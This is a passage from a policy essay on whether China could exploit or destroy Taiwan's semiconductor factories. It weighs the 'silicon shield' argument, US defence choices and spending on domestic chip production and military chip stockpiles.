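McCallion replies that China could not keep the factories running. Fighting could damage the buildings, and many engineers would leave or refuse to work for an occupier. Even intact plants would need machines, spare parts and materials from countries that had become China's enemies. These include EUV machines from ASML and other essential equipment from three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. McCallion cites an industry count of at least 50 such bottlenecks in the supply chain,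 most of them in the United States or allied countries. The congressional commission, which he also quotes, adds that an unplanned shutdown damages a factory's equipment, and repairs can take months or years.

The reply is convincing for the newest chips. An EUV line needs constant servicing and SMIC has never run one, so China would probably get little output from TSMC's 2 and 3 nm lines before they failed. At least one Chinese economist has nevertheless urged Beijing to seize TSMC if the West imposes sanctions like those on Russia.

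The argument is less convincing for older factories, which McCallion hardly discusses. Plants at 28 nm and above do not use EUV. China already has many of them and the engineers to run them, so it could restart some of Taiwan's if it could replace the foreign materials. McCallion's reasoning also allows for a smaller gain. Chinese engineers who took apart captured EUV machines would learn something, even if they never made a chip with them. That knowledge would be worth much less than a gain of two generations, and it might take years to matter.

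Beijing could harm its rival without running Taiwan's factories. If they stopped, the advantage of countries outside China at 7 nm and below would fall from 16:1 to 7:1, even if China never produced a wafer there. Work warned about what China could gain, but destroying or blockading the factories would give it much of the relative gain with far less difficulty.

### The silicon shield

Supporters of the silicon shield make two claims. China will not attack because it needs Taiwan's chips, and the United States will protect Taiwan for the same reason. A simple inequality helps to separate the motives. Attacking would pay for Beijing if

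*U* + *D* > *W* + *S*

where *U* is the value it puts on ruling Taiwan, *D* is the value of denying Taiwan's chips to the United States, *W* is the cost of a war and *S* is the cost to China of losing those chips itself. The shield against China is *S*.

McCallion thinks *S* is too small to matter. If Beijing feared losing the chips, he argues, it would wait until it could make its own, and if it accepted the far larger losses of fighting the United States, losing the chips would not stop it. The second half of this argument is too strong, because Beijing might value Taiwan only slightly more than the losses it expected from a war, and also losing the chips could then change its decision. The first half is better. The chips would still deter Beijing while it waited, but that protection would end once China no longer needed TSMC. McCallion also suggests that trust in the shield helped keep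 Taiwan's defence spending low, which would have made *W* smaller.

Ben Thompson of Stratechery is concerned with *D*. American AI depends physically on factories in Taiwan, which Chinese missiles could destroy without an invasion. He argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to disable TSMC. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worried about the same incentive. Thompson concludes, unusually, that the United States should want China to depend on TSMC. He supports selling Nvidia chips to China and would let Huawei use TSMC, but would ban sales of chipmaking machines to Chinese factories. More chip sales would raise *S* and lower *D* in the inequality.

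A missile strike on the factories would not bring China closer to ruling Taiwan, so its benefits would not include *U*. Beijing would risk war with the United States and a worldwide depression only to deny the Americans new chips. It would also gain little at first, because the data centres that run American AI would keep working. The strike makes most sense if Chinese leaders believe that the United States is a few years from a decisive lead and needs new chips to reach it. They have less reason to believe that at present, since American AI models are only months ahead. The danger Thompson describes would grow if the American lead grew.

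His remedy has a drawback too, because the chips that make China dependent also improve its AI, including its military AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared selling such chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The remedy also depends on Beijing's agreement, since the United States can offer China access to TSMC but cannot make China rely on it. The proposed rule against foreign foundries suggests that Beijing has noticed this dependence and wants to end it.

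### Defending Taiwan

McCallion concludes that semiconductors are largely irrelevant to whether the United States should defend Taiwan. On cost alone, he is right about a war that has already begun. By Bloomberg's estimates, an American intervention that turned a blockade into a war would roughly double the first-year economic loss, and it would probably wreck the factories it was meant to save. Chips would not be a good reason to intervene, although the United States might have others, such as its alliances or the freedom of Taiwan's 23 million people.

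Whether to deter a war is a separate question, and a large loss of chips is a reason to do so. If a war would cost the world $10.6 trillion, a policy that made it one percentage point less likely would be worth about $106 billion. The dispute is over which policies would make war less likely. Supporters of a stronger American presence in the Pacific expect it to deter an attack. McCallion fears that it would provoke one and wants Washington to reassure Beijing by avoiding high-level visits, explicit promises to defend Taiwan and large military build-ups. Hsiao would instead use American dependence on Taiwan to make a business case for stability, both at home and in talks with Beijing.

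The length of the technology lag does not settle how the United States should approach Taiwan's defense. The United States could still decide to defend Taiwan even if Samsung could replace TSMC within a year. If replacement took a decade, peace would be more valuable, but that would not show whether warships or reassurance was more likely to keep it.

### Paying for factories at home

A country that intends to stay out of a war over Taiwan has at least as much reason to prepare for losing Taiwan's chips as one that would fight, so the case for subsidising American factories doesn't depend on a willingness to fight. McCallion favours production at home and in allied countries, but as economic policy, not defence policy. The military evidence suggests different spending priorities from those Washington has followed.

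Weatherington points out that the 2022 CHIPS Act, which set aside $39 billion for factories, was mainly meant to revive commercial leadership, not to protect weapons. The cheapest way to protect weapons is probably to identify the chips they contain and stockpile them. Bean and Kuehn cite estimates that two years' worth of all the military and aerospace chips sold in the world would cost between about $14 billion and $50 billion, and the United States would need only some of them. Stockpiling suits military chips unusually well because a missile that stays in service for 30 years can use the same chip throughout. It can't help with chips that nobody makes any more, or with new weapons whose designs are still changing.

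Packaging deserves more money than it has received. Coleman's panel judged that tampering is most likely during design, packaging, testing and configuration, and least likely while a modern factory is making the wafers. It advised the Pentagon to invest accordingly. The panel was writing about sabotage, but a packaging plant in the United States would also let the country use the wafers it already makes. For older chips, subsidies would have to keep unprofitable lines open. Aviation Week's *How Aerospace Can Improve Its Supply Of Semiconductors* reports that chipmakers often find such parts not worth producing. Fewer than 1,000 F-35s had been built when Apple was selling 225 million phones a year.

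Advanced factories also have a military purpose, mostly to make chips for AI. The National Academies committee wants the Pentagon to become a "fast follower" that adopts new commercial chips as soon as companies release them, and it warns that the armed forces may be unable to do without chips made abroad. Intel's and TSMC's plants in Arizona can eventually supply the armed forces. They would also reduce *D*, Beijing's reward for destroying the factories in Taiwan, because the United States would have less to lose. The reward stays high until American plants can make and package AI chips in quantity, which will take several years, and Chinese leaders can see the construction schedule.
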